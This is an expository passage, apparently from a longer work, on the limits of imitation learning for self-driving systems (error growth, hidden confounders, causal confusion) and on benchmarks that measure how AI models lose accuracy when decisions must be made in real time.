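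Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the copy's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. In both tests, however, the demonstrator was a trained program, and people are much less likely to satisfy the assumptions. When the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same state, as people often do, the number of runs needed can grow with T² again if every step counts. The shortfall also shrinks more slowly as runs are added, so cutting it to a tenth can take a hundred times as many runs instead of ten times. Foster and colleagues proved that this difficulty affects every method of imitation, including those that question the demonstrator during training.

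The assumption that the demonstrator's rule belongs to the chosen family is also doubtful. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) argues that in many practical cases there is no reason to expect a simple family to contain the rule, and that human feedback in particular is unlikely to be consistent enough for this. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't fully reproduce the demonstrator, and treats interaction with the environment as the way to avoid quadratic growth.

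The kart's controller probably broke this assumption too. It calculated the steering angle as a weighted sum of pixel colours, and the human expert almost certainly did not steer that way. That may be why extra laps didn't help. A large modern network can represent far more complicated rules, so the kart's failure is weak evidence that a car trained on many thousands of hours of driving would fail the same way. Foster and colleagues accept that questioning the demonstrator may still help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.

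### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A policy that only chooses between braking and carrying on can match the demonstrator exactly. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a cloned steering policy will almost always be off by at least a fraction of a degree. Practically every run will contain a disagreement, and p will be close to 1. The important question for steering is whether these small differences stay small.

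Suppose a car is 1 millimetre off the demonstrator's path, and each step increases the gap by 10 percent. After 50 steps the gap is 12 centimetres, and after 100 steps it is almost 14 metres. If each step instead reduces the gap by 10 percent, the gap never exceeds 1 centimetre, even if the policy adds a new 1-millimetre error at every step.

Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a copy's errors can grow exponentially even in seemingly harmless systems, where the demonstrator is stable and both demonstrator and copy follow simple, smooth rules. When actions come from a fixed list, by contrast, errors grow at most polynomially, for example as T², where T is the number of steps. Recordings of a steady driver cover only a narrow band of positions, so they don't show what to do just outside it, and a policy that fits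 the recordings very well may steer the wrong way there. If the system itself can be unstable, as when a robot balances a pole, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

These proofs show that bad cases exist, but they don't show how common they are. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task.

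Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning avoids this kind of growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. A company could approach this condition by having its drivers repeatedly start off-centre on a test track and steer back. That is safer than DAgger because no unfinished policy has to drive, but the recordings would cover only the disturbances the company chose to introduce.

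### When the demonstrator responds to something the copy can't see

More varied recordings can teach a policy to recover from its own errors, but they can't supply a cue that the system can't sense. If a hidden cue affects both the demonstrator's actions and the recorded measurements, it can deprive the policy of information and also create a misleading link between the two. Statisticians call such a cue an *unobserved confounder*.

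*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which an ant-like robot has to find its way through a simulated maze in the wind. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing. The policy trained to copy the demonstrator doesn't, but it has a compass whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and the wind. The compass doesn't affect what happens next, but in the recorded demonstrations an eastward gust may both make the compass point east and lead the demonstrator to turn right. A policy trained on all the available information can then learn to turn right whenever the compass points east. This works while the wind blows as it did in the recordings, but when the wind changes, the robot turns into walls.

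Their remedy is to work out from a diagram of causes and effects which measurements a policy can safely use. A set of measurements is safe if it blocks every route that could link the action to the outcome, other than through the action's own effects. In the maze, the policy should use the robot's position, joint angles and speeds, and ignore the compass.

Tagor and colleagues tested this with behaviour cloning and three methods (GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn) that derive a reward-like training signal from the demonstrations and then practise in the maze. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal after the wind changed. The demonstrator succeeded in 88 percent of attempts in the medium maze and 56 percent in the large one.

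| Method | Medium maze, with compass | Medium maze, causal version | Large maze, with compass | Large maze, causal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 78% | 0% | 40% |
| GAIL | 0% | 74% | 0% | 7% |
| SQIL | 0% | 91% | 0% | 45% |
| IQ-Learn | 0% | 84% | 0% | 59% |

The flaw barely showed during training. While the wind still blew as in the recordings, the compass helped predict the demonstrator, so the versions of the three practising methods that used it scored about as well as the causal versions, and sometimes better. An engineer who set aside some of the recordings for testing could therefore have picked the version that later failed every time.

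The causal versions also received a short history of recent steps, which improved their results, so dropping the compass may not account for the whole gap. But a missing history can't easily explain why policies that did well in training failed completely when the wind changed. How much harm a hidden cause does depends on how strongly it acts, and the effect was weaker for a human-shaped robot whose sensor was sensitive to ground tremors. In its medium maze, plain cloning succeeded in 5 percent of attempts and causal cloning in 10 percent. In its large maze, even the demonstrator succeeded only 7 percent of the time, and the two versions of cloning did not clearly differ.

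More data of the same kind doesn't repair the flaw. Suppose drivers slow down for children near the road, and a car's sensors can recognise ice-cream vans but not children. In the town where a company makes its recordings, 90 percent of parked vans have children nearby, so drivers slow down for 90 percent of vans. The company can estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points from 100 vans, or about 0.6 from 10,000. In the next town, most of the vans are parked at a depot and only 10 percent have children nearby. The policy's estimate is wrong by 80 points there, however many vans the company recorded in the first town. Recordings from many towns would reveal that vans are an unreliable sign, but the sensors still wouldn't detect the children. The car needs a sensor that can, and the company has to know that its drivers are looking for children.

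Bo and Ghassami (2026) analyze this case mathematically in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*. They find that when a system observes part of the relevant state only through noisy measurements, and conditions differ between training and use, cloning can have a bias that more data doesn't remove. If conditions stay the same, they consider cloning from the noisy measurements sensible. In one of their examples, a driver brakes according to how slippery the road has just felt, but the car records only indirect signs, such as wheel slip and temperature, which vary between vehicles and with the weather. Doctors similarly respond to how ill a patient is, but hospital records contain test results that depend partly on how each hospital calibrates its equipment.

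They propose that, in each visible state, the policy should instead take the action the expert would choose most often across all hidden conditions. This makes the policy less sensitive to changes in the measurements, but it can be a poor rule when some errors do much more harm than others. If a child is hidden behind 1 percent of parked cars, and a driver with some cue that the child is there would brake only in those cases, the most common action is to keep driving, so the policy would keep driving every time.

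Tagor and colleagues' method also requires someone to know the diagram of causes and effects. That is possible for a maze the researchers built themselves, but nobody can draw a complete causal diagram of a street.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also pick up a misleading cue even when the recordings contain everything it needs. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their best-known example, a camera inside a car records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause.

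Such a policy can look extremely accurate. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the driver brakes once, for three seconds, in a five-minute drive. A policy that brakes whenever the light was on in the previous image is wrong on only two of the 3,000 images, when the braking starts and when it stops, for an error rate of 0.07 percent. But when this policy drives the car, the light never comes on, so the car never brakes.

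Covering the dashboard light would help, even though it removes information. Bo and Ghassami cite de Haan and colleagues' work to show that additional information can make a cloned policy worse. DAgger should also help. When the policy failed to brake, the demonstrator would say that it should have braked, which would add cases to the data where braking was right although the light was off. Questioning the demonstrator is much less useful in the ice-cream van example, because the policy still couldn't tell which vans had children nearby.

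### Predicting people and deciding well

Even a perfect copy would only be as good as the person it copied. Foster and colleagues let the demonstrator follow any rule, good or bad, and their guarantees limit only how much worse the copy can perform than the demonstrator.

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in Nature in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt so far to predict human choices in general. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. They reported that, in nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when they changed the story or structure of a task, which suggests that it had not merely memorised its training data.

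Jeffrey Bowers and other critics replied that predicting people's choices doesn't make Centaur a model of how people think. In their tests, it could repeat far longer strings of digits than people can hold in memory. Gonzalez warned of this gap between outcome and process. Results on variations of familiar tasks don't show how such a model would behave in a situation quite unlike its training data.

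Centaur's makers trained it to predict people's choices, including bad ones, which is the more important point for delegation. A perfect model of the students who tried the bat-and-ball puzzle would often give the wrong answer of 10 cents, and a perfect model of the simulator drivers who met the ambiguous oncoming car would usually crash.

Engineers can improve on the demonstrators by having the policy always choose the most probable action, instead of choosing each action as often as people do. If drivers brake for a visible ball 97 percent of the time and miss it 3 percent of the time, the policy will always brake. This removes lapses, as Goldberg's formulas did for clinicians. But if only a few drivers notice a subtle danger, the policy will copy the majority's mistake. Engineers can't tell from the recordings alone whether a rare action was a lapse or a better decision.

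### Learning from rewards instead

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward that scores what the policy does. In imitation learning, by contrast, the policy learns from the difference between its behaviour and the demonstrations (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Because a reward doesn't measure resemblance to a person, reinforcement learning can produce a policy better than any demonstrator. This is easiest when the reward is sound and the policy can practise safely, as in a board game with clear rules for winning.

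Engineers who train a driving policy by trial and error have to decide for themselves how to weigh a child's safety against everyone else's journeys, because trial and error only finds the policy that scores best under the rewards they set. Suppose they give the policy 1 point per kilometre and take away 1,000 points for each collision, and the best it can manage while driving is one collision every 500 kilometres. Driving then loses an average of 1 point per kilometre, so the best-scoring policy is to stay parked. If they reduce the penalty to 100 points, the best-scoring policy drives and accepts a collision every 500 kilometres.

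Practice is just as difficult. If a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 kilometres, 1,000 such emergencies would take 100 million kilometres of driving, and an unfinished policy would handle many of them badly. A simulator can produce the same number in an afternoon, but the policy then learns from simulated children, who may behave differently from real ones. The maze experiments illustrate the danger, because the three methods that practised in the maze did so in the old wind, and with the compass they failed as completely as cloning did.

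Trial and error can also fail in long tasks because the policy rarely gets far enough to learn about the later stages. In the large ant maze, even the causal version of GAIL learned to navigate only about the first two-thirds of the route. Engineers often clone a person's decisions first so that trial and error starts from reasonable behaviour. Tagor and colleagues built their demonstrators this way.

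### Worst cases and missing delays

Most of the bounds on error growth describe the worst case. For the 1,000-step drive with a 0.1 percent error rate, T²ε is 1,000, so the bound allows every step to be wrong and doesn't predict what a real car would do. The more encouraging guarantees rely on assumptions that engineers can't check for a human driver, such as the assumption that the network can represent the driver's rule. Engineers therefore have to measure how far errors grow by running the policy in a closed loop.

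The standard theory also assumes that each action takes effect in the state in which the policy chose it. This hides a problem with recordings of real traffic, which pair a driver's response with a later scene than the one that prompted it. Suppose a ball appears and an average driver starts to slow down 0.63 seconds later. The recording pairs braking with the scene at 0.63 seconds, when the ball is well into the road, and pairs all the earlier scenes with carrying on. A policy that copies these pairs exactly will not choose to brake until the scene looks as it did at 0.63 seconds. With an action age of 0.5 seconds, the car starts to slow down after 1.13 seconds. The human driver would have stopped short of the ball, but the copy would reach it at about 24 km/h. Engineers can reduce this delay by pairing each scene with what the driver did a moment later, but only if they know how long both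 the driver and the machine take to respond.

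## Experiments in which the world does not wait

The theory of imitation mostly leaves out how long a decision takes. To measure how that time affects performance, researchers give a model the same task with the clock paused while it decides and with the clock running. Models that do well with the clock paused often fail when it runs, but slowness explains only some of the failures.

### Speed and quality in one formula

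A decision succeeds if it is the right choice and if it still matters when it takes effect. If these two things are independent, their probabilities multiply:

success = q × P(t)

Here q is the probability of choosing well, t is the action age, and P(t) is the probability that the opportunity is still open after t seconds.

In an invented example, a quick decider acts after 0.5 seconds and chooses well 70 percent of the time, while a slow one acts after 5 seconds and chooses well 90 percent of the time. If an open opportunity is equally likely to close in the next second however long it has lasted, its length follows an exponential distribution. The probability that it is still open after t seconds, P(t), is then e^(−t/m), where m is the average length. If opportunities last 4 seconds on average, the quick decider's success rate is 0.70 × e^(−0.5/4), or 62 percent, and the slow one's is 0.90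 × e^(−5/4), or 26 percent.

| Average length of an opportunity | Quick decider | Slow decider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 62% | 26% |
| 18 s | 68% | 68% |
| 60 s | 69% | 83% |

The two success rates are equal when m = 4.5 / ln(0.90/0.70), or about 18 seconds. The quick decider does better when m is smaller and the slow one when it is larger, so a single ranking of the two would be misleading.

The result also depends on how opportunities end. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where the loss grows steadily with delay, from a deadline, where delay causes little or no loss up to a certain point and a large loss after it. If every opportunity in the example lasted exactly 4 seconds, the slow decider would always fail and the quick one would still succeed 70 percent of the time. If they all lasted 6 seconds, the slow decider would succeed 90 percent of the time. The ball on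 the residential street involves both a deadline and urgency, because the driver can delay up to 0.93 seconds and still stop short of it, but any delay beyond that makes the impact harder.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that as delay reduces an action's value, the probability needed to justify the action rises. Suppose a needless stop loses 1 unit of utility and braking at once for a real child gains 99. Braking at once is then worthwhile if the chance of a child is above 1 percent. If braking a second later would gain only 19 units, the chance would have to be above 5 percent.

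A late action can do harm, but the formula counts it only as useless. The snake that turned left one step too late would have lived longer if it had not turned. Most tasks also take many decisions, and a late one changes the situation in which the next is made.

### The same tasks on three clocks

Jingyu Tang and colleagues built *Realtime-Bench* to separate these effects. It contains 30 tasks on mock websites and 20 in browser games. In one web task, the model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In one game, it has to steer a moving snake until the snake has eaten five apples. The researchers tested 12 models: seven general ones, three designed for live conversation, and two decision models. Eleven received one screenshot a second, in most cases with a list of clickable items. The decision model Jev can't read images, so it received a text description of each page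 and attempted only the web tasks. A model that took longer than a second to answer missed the updates in between.

Besides a paused clock, the benchmark has a live one, which the researchers call the wall clock, and a token clock, which charges for the text a model writes, including its private reasoning. Tokens are the short chunks (often a word or part of a word) in which language models read and write. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had already used a similar clock for simple games. In *Realtime-Bench*, a response of n tokens delays the action by:

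Δt = n / (B × f)

f is the number of screenshots per second and B the number of tokens charged to each interval between them. In the main tests f was 1 and B was 64, so a response of 640 tokens took effect after 10 seconds.

In real time, GPT-6 Astra had the best single run, completing 44 percent of the tasks. It averaged about 42 percent over three runs, and with high reasoning effort it completed 36 percent of the tasks in all three. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 27 percent, and no other model averaged more than 18. Astra took 3.3 to 4 seconds per decision. OpenAI's decision model took only 1.1 seconds but completed just 9 percent of the tasks, so in terms of the formula, its high P(t) didn't make up for its low q.

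Six models also ran on the other two clocks. The table gives the results for two of them, with low and high reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

With high effort, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 70 percent on the paused clock to 14 percent on the wall clock. It also lost more than half its successes on the token clock, so the length of its reasoning explains a large part of the drop. Gemini with low effort lost only 6 points on the token clock but 32 on the wall clock. Most of that loss must come from delays that the token clock leaves out, such as the time taken to send a screenshot over the network and process it. Faster servers could reduce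 those delays without changing what the model writes.

On the paused clock, all six models scored higher with high effort than with low effort. On the wall clock, all six scored lower with high effort, averaged over three runs. Three lost 6 or 7 points, and the other three lost less than 3, which could be chance. Tang and colleagues call the effect of more reasoning on the wall clock mixed, citing Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which rose from 6 to 8 percent in the first run but fell from 13 to 11 percent on average over all three. Astra and two other models that ran only on the wall clock scored about the same at both levels.

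The researchers also varied the number of tokens that counted as one second. Claude Opus 5's score rose gradually, from 30 percent at 32 tokens a second to 44 at 64, 56 at 128, and 62 when tokens took no time. Kimi K3's score rose from 24 percent at 64 tokens a second to 58 at 128, almost its score when tokens took no time. Claude's gradual gains look like the effect of urgency, while Kimi's jump looks like the effect of a deadline that its usual response narrowly missed at 64 tokens a second. But there were only 50 tasks, so each one changes a score by 2 points, and not every model improved steadily.

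### People on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task with a mouse and keyboard. Participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked, but saw the website or game only after pressing Start.

People succeeded in 72.0 percent of their attempts at the games, and the best agent succeeded in 31.7 percent. On the web tasks, people succeeded in 7.3 percent of their attempts and Astra in 52.2 percent. In the games, people averaged 0.87 seconds between actions, while the agents averaged between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds.

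Across all 50 tasks, people succeeded in 33 percent of attempts and Astra with high effort in 43 percent. Astra's lead depends on the mix of tasks, since 30 of the 50 were on websites. With equal numbers of games and web tasks, both would score about 40 percent.

The result for web tasks is surprising because the researchers designed them to be feasible for people. They attribute it to people needing more time to understand unfamiliar rules, while models could take in detailed instructions quickly. The participants were also new to these websites. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, skilled intuition requires practice, so the 7.3 percent is little evidence of how an experienced booking clerk would perform. Games such as Snake depend on quick reactions to simple cues, which most people have practised in some form for years.

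### How the models failed

The researchers had GPT-6 Astra review the record of each attempt that failed on the wall clock and name a single main cause. It labelled 2,326 failures.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoned for too long | 19.0% |
| Acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted | 13.0% |
| Missed or misread a change | 9.0% |
| Ran out of time or stopped early, with no more specific cause | 20.6% |
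| Clicked, typed or pressed the wrong thing | 15.8% |
| Misunderstood the task or an image, or reasoned wrongly | 22.6% |

The first three causes make up the 41 percent of failures that the researchers attribute to poor real-time judgement. The share due to slowness of any kind may be larger, because the unfinished attempts include some that a slow server held up. Astra labelled its own failures as well as the others', and left about 9 percent of all failures unlabelled because the evidence was unclear. The researchers used automatic checks on its labels, so the shares are rough.

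In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move but didn't limit its reasoning to fit. It checked and rechecked the coordinates for 12.5 seconds and ran out of time.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed a task on a mock cruise website for reasons that had little to do with speed. It had to take cancelled cruises off sale, and it found both cancelled departures and closed them to bookings. After 100 seconds, an update to the orders changed the cancelled 13:00 cruise from full to 14 places available, which put it back on sale. Six seconds later, the model received a screenshot that showed the change. It waited ten seconds and then continued without closing the cruise again, so customers could still book it.

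The model had time to close the cruise again and all the context it needed. Its context included the company's cancellation of the 13:00 departure, and the screenshot showed places for sale. Tang and colleagues suggest that models may rely too much on the text record of their past actions, or on their earlier solutions, and too little on changes on the screen. A faster model with the same weakness would also leave the cruise on sale.

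Quick models had trouble with this kind of judgement too. Among the three tested models without adjustable reasoning, including both decision models, only 0.7 percent of failures came from reasoning for too long. But 26.1 percent came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment, about twice the share for the other models.

### Slowing the world down by degrees

The formula predicts how quickly a slow model should recover as the world slows down. *Gym-Anything-RT* can test this because its 100 minigames can run at a fraction of normal speed. In one, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, with very high reasoning effort, at four game speeds and with the clock paused.

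Slowing a game by a factor of s makes every opportunity last s times as long. If q is 75 percent, the success rate when the game is paused, then the 9 percent success rate at normal speed implies that t/m is about 2.1. The predicted success rate at other speeds is then 0.75 × e^(−2.1/s).

| Speed of the game | Astra's success rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | (used to fit the formula) |
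| 4 times slower | 17% | 44% |
| 16 times slower | 48% | 66% |
| 64 times slower | 57% | 73% |
| Paused | 75% | (used to fit the formula) |

Astra improved with more time, but much more slowly than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the games differ in pace. The few that Astra could win at normal speed were probably the slowest, and the fastest ones need far more slowing than an average suggests. Even at one sixty-fourth of normal speed, Astra remained 18 points below its paused score. The researchers suggest that some tasks are hard as long as anything keeps moving. A company therefore can't reliably predict how its system will perform in real time by measuring it once on a paused clock and putting its response time into the formula.

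More reasoning helped Astra only when it had time to reason. Very high effort raised its success rate from 8 to 9 percent at normal speed, from 42 to 57 percent at one sixty-fourth of normal speed, and from 58 to 75 percent on the paused clock. One of the researchers, who hadn't seen the games before, won 9 of 20 randomly chosen games at normal speed, in about two minutes each. One person and 20 games are too few for a reliable comparison, but the result shows that a person can win some of the games that Astra lost.

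### A slow model against a quick one

Pan and colleagues compared a slow, capable model with a quick one on the same tasks. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, is unrelated to Tang and colleagues' *Realtime-Bench*. It has 180 tasks in six games, and the scores below come from ten test tasks per game. Snake and Tetris are the familiar games. In Mario, the player runs and jumps across platforms. In Temple, the player avoids obstacles, in River they steer and shoot, and in Bird they flap at the right moment to pass between pipes.

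The slow model, GPT-6.1 Sol, took about 19 seconds per response on average, while TypeSafe's decision model Jev took about half a second. Both received a text description of the game and a list of legal actions. While a model was deciding, the game continued to follow the model's last command, so Mario might keep running towards an enemy. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a target, such as clearing 260 lines in Tetris.

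| Game | Sol, paused | Jev, paused | Sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

Sol did better than Jev in all the paused games but River, while Jev did better in all six games when they ran live. Sol's best paused game was Tetris, but it made no progress in the live version, where its typical response took 31 seconds. A piece drops at least one row every 0.45 seconds, so several pieces would land before each answer arrived. In live Snake, Sol's typical response took 14 seconds, enough time for about 21 moves.

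Jev also scored about half as much with the clock running as with the game paused, although it typically answered within about a second. That can be too slow, because Snake moves every 0.67 seconds and a half-second delay can make a jump in Temple too late. When Pan and colleagues ran the games at twice their live speed, Jev's average fell by about another half, to 6.6. Sol's average was already so low that it had little room to fall, and it stayed at about 1.5.

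Bird was the only game in which Jev did no worse when the game ran live than when it was paused. In Bird, each of Jev's answers scheduled several flaps, which the game carried out while Jev worked on its next answer. Pan and colleagues think this may explain the result, but they didn't test it separately. If they are right, letting a model commit to a short plan could protect it from some delay, as long as nothing unexpected happens while the plan runs.

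These scores don't mean that quick models play well. The best of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested averaged 16.62 on the live clock. The researchers later had Sol write instructions for Jev between games.

### A war game between language models

In all three of these benchmarks the environment sets the pace, but in a contest the opponent sets it and gets extra moves when the other player is slow. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-player war game on a hexagonal grid. The models command identical armies, and each sees only part of the map. In one version the players take turns with no time limit, and in the other both can act at any time.

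The reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches in the turn-based version. In the real-time version, it won 21 percent of its matches and came 17th out of 18. However, Li and colleagues used partly overlapping sets of models in the two versions, so Kimi-K2-Thinking didn't face all the same opponents.

Two versions of one open model, Qwen3-30B, make a fairer comparison, because each took part in both contests. Only one of them reasons in writing before it acts.

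| Version of Qwen3-30B | Matches won, turn-based | Matches won, real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 50% | 42% |
| Answers directly | 23% | 73% |

In a separate comparison, the version that answers directly issued 492 commands per game, while the reasoning version issued only 95. The direct version made errors in 31 percent of its commands, compared with 19 percent for the reasoning version, but it still issued about 340 valid commands per game, compared with 77. It could tolerate more errors because it had more chances to correct them, which the formula for a single decision doesn't take into account.

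Speed explains only part of the results. Kimi's direct version also did badly in real time, winning 34 percent of its matches. GLM-4.6 did well in both versions of the game, winning 71 percent of turn-based matches and 75 percent of real-time ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the fast servers that ran it, so the real-time ranking partly reflects the companies' equipment. The models also came from different generations, and some were already old by the time of the March 2026 study. The study is therefore better evidence for the reversal than for the strength of any particular model. The reversal also matches the one Pan and colleagues found in different games.

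### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies includes anything like the ball on the street. *Realtime-Bench* sends one screenshot a second, and at 50 km/h the driver's time budget is 0.93 seconds, so the ball could roll out just after one screenshot and the last moment to brake could pass before the next. Pan and colleagues' text descriptions avoid this problem but remove the need to interpret images. In Temple, the text includes a list of the visible hazards and an estimate of how long the player has before reaching them. A car has to work both out from its sensors, which takes time and introduces errors.

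Games and mock websites have fixed rules, and their designers know everything that can happen in them. Even the cruise task, which tests whether a model detects that a fact has changed, uses a planned change. High scores on these tests would therefore not show that a model can handle an open environment. Low scores are more informative, because a model that can't keep up with Snake is unlikely to keep up with traffic if it has to decide in the same way.

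The models were also general-purpose ones that hadn't been trained for these games. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference training can make. The researchers trained copies of one small language model to play Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. One copy practised on a paused clock. Another practised while the game kept moving, under gradually rising time pressure, and received new observations while it reasoned. A third could reason only up to a fixed limit before acting. The researchers then tested all three on a Frogger task absent from their training, crossing the road and returning to the starting square.

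| Tokens the model can write before the cars move | Trained on a paused clock | Trained with a fixed limit | Trained in the moving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49% won | 97% won | 95% won |
| 200 | 8% | 28% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27% | 88% |
| 50 | 0% | 24% | 69% |

The copy trained on a paused clock lost only when a car hit it while it was still thinking. The copy with the fixed limit always moved in time and lost only through bad moves. The copy trained in the moving game learned to vary how long it thought, and kept both kinds of error fairly low until the pressure was highest. Much of the drop in general models' performance on a live clock may therefore come from how companies train them rather than from reasoning in words itself. However, Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games and measured time in tokens. Their gradual training also requires controlling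 the speed of the world, which is impossible on a real street.

In the main tests, the general models also had to choose every action themselves. When *Gym-Anything-RT* let Astra write and run programs, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 percent. For the keyboard with moving keys, it wrote a program that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Astra still had to specify in advance what the program should look for, so this works best when someone can predict what will matter.

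Response times also depend on the servers, the network and the number of other customers, and companies can shorten them within months without changing the model. With high effort, GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for live conversation, came third of six on *Realtime-Bench*'s wall clock but fifth on its token clock, which removes the advantage of fast servers. If the slow decider in the invented example answered in 1 second instead of 5, with the same accuracy, the break-even point would fall from 18 seconds to 2. When opportunities lasted 4 seconds on average, it would succeed 70 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the quick decider. It would still be too slow in the driving example, where the window for stopping short of the ball is 0.93 seconds.

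## Experiments with quick models, alone and paired with slow ones

Decision models kept up with live games better than reasoning models did, but they usually made worse choices when the game was paused. That gap in quality varies with the kind of decision, and researchers have now measured it on many decisions outside games. They have also tried to narrow it by having a slow model do some of the reasoning, either beforehand or alongside the quick model.

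### How a decision model answers

A request to a decision model consists of a state, which describes the situation in a few named pieces of text, and one or more questions. The answer to each question is a yes or no, a choice from a list of up to 255 options, or a score on a scale of up to ten levels. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Jev answered nine questions about a software vulnerability. It gave a probability of almost 100 percent that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network. For severity, it gave level 4 a probability of 76 percent and level 3 a probability of 19 percent.

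On the residential street, the state might include a small, pale object rolling into the road 25 metres ahead, and the options might be "carry on", "brake gently" and "brake hard". The model has to choose from this list even if the best action isn't on it.

A decision model is quick because its network processes the request once and returns all the probabilities together. A model that writes its answer normally has to run again for every token. GPT-6 Luna, the language model behind OpenAI's Decisions API, wrote an average of 40 tokens per request when it answered in text.

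To get probabilities from ordinary open language models, Chen and colleagues compared how likely each model was to begin its answer with each option's label. If z is the logarithm of that likelihood, the probability of option k out of K options is:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose the model's first word would be the label for "brake" 60 percent of the time, the label for "carry on" 20 percent of the time, and some other word the rest of the time. The formula leaves out the other words and rescales the two labels to 75 and 25 percent.

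Chen and colleagues measured a median response time of 140 milliseconds for the Decisions API, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of 100 to 180 milliseconds on some tasks. Jev took 321 milliseconds, and GPT-6 Luna took 1,276 when writing its answers. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres in the time the Decisions API takes to respond, 4.5 metres in the time Jev takes, and 18 metres in the time Luna takes.

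### Accuracy on recorded decisions

Chen and colleagues' benchmark contains 92,125 questions from 268 public sources, as well as 138 closed-loop environments. They tested 30 models, ten of them decision models. The main comparison uses 78,362 of the questions, grouped into 87 tasks that each ask for a judgement about a text, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a patch fixes a bug. The correct answers come from the original sources, which include test results and expert labels.

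| Model | How it answers | Accuracy | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasons briefly, then writes | 81.1% | 2.29 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | Writes without reasoning | 77.4% | 1.45 s |
| Gemma-4-31B | One pass, read from labels | 73.9% | 0.06 s |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0% | 0.23 s |
| Jev | Decision model | 72.6% | 0.32 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | Writes without reasoning | 71.2% | 1.28 s |
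| OpenAI Decisions API | Decision model | 68.6% | 0.14 s |

The response times aren't strictly comparable, because Gemma and Vega ran on idle servers in the laboratory while the other five answered over the internet. Even so, the best decision models were about as accurate as Luna and several times faster. Opus was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than Jev, but it cost about 200 times as much per request and took seven times as long, so in the street example the car would have passed the ball before Opus answered.

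We can put these figures into the formula from the last section, using accuracy as an estimate of the chance of choosing well. If an open opportunity is equally likely to close at any moment, Opus succeeds more often than Jev only when opportunities last longer than about 18 seconds on average. Sorting a customer's messages allows that much time, but braking doesn't.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of question.

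| Kind of question | Jev | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| Finding and matching documents | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Dialogue | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| Computer code | 65.9% | 82.0% |
| Tables, logs and other structured data | 78.7% | 95.2% |
| Forecasting | 44.1% | 61.6% |

Jev came close to Opus on tasks that depend mostly on recognising the kind of text given, but fell well behind on those where the answer often has to be worked out in steps. One benchmark question, for example, asks which date comes 80 days after 18 March 1968. The tie on safety questions may overstate how well Jev compares with Opus, because refusals counted as wrong answers and many of these questions contain offensive text that a model might refuse to process. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.9 percent on the safety questions.

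Some of the sources are several years old, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The questions also come as text that someone has already selected, whereas a self-driving car first has to identify what is in front of it and which parts of the scene are relevant.

### How far to trust the probabilities

To judge the probabilities, Chen and colleagues used the *Brier score*. For each option, it takes the difference between the model's probability and the right value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squares:

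Brier score = Σ (p − t)²

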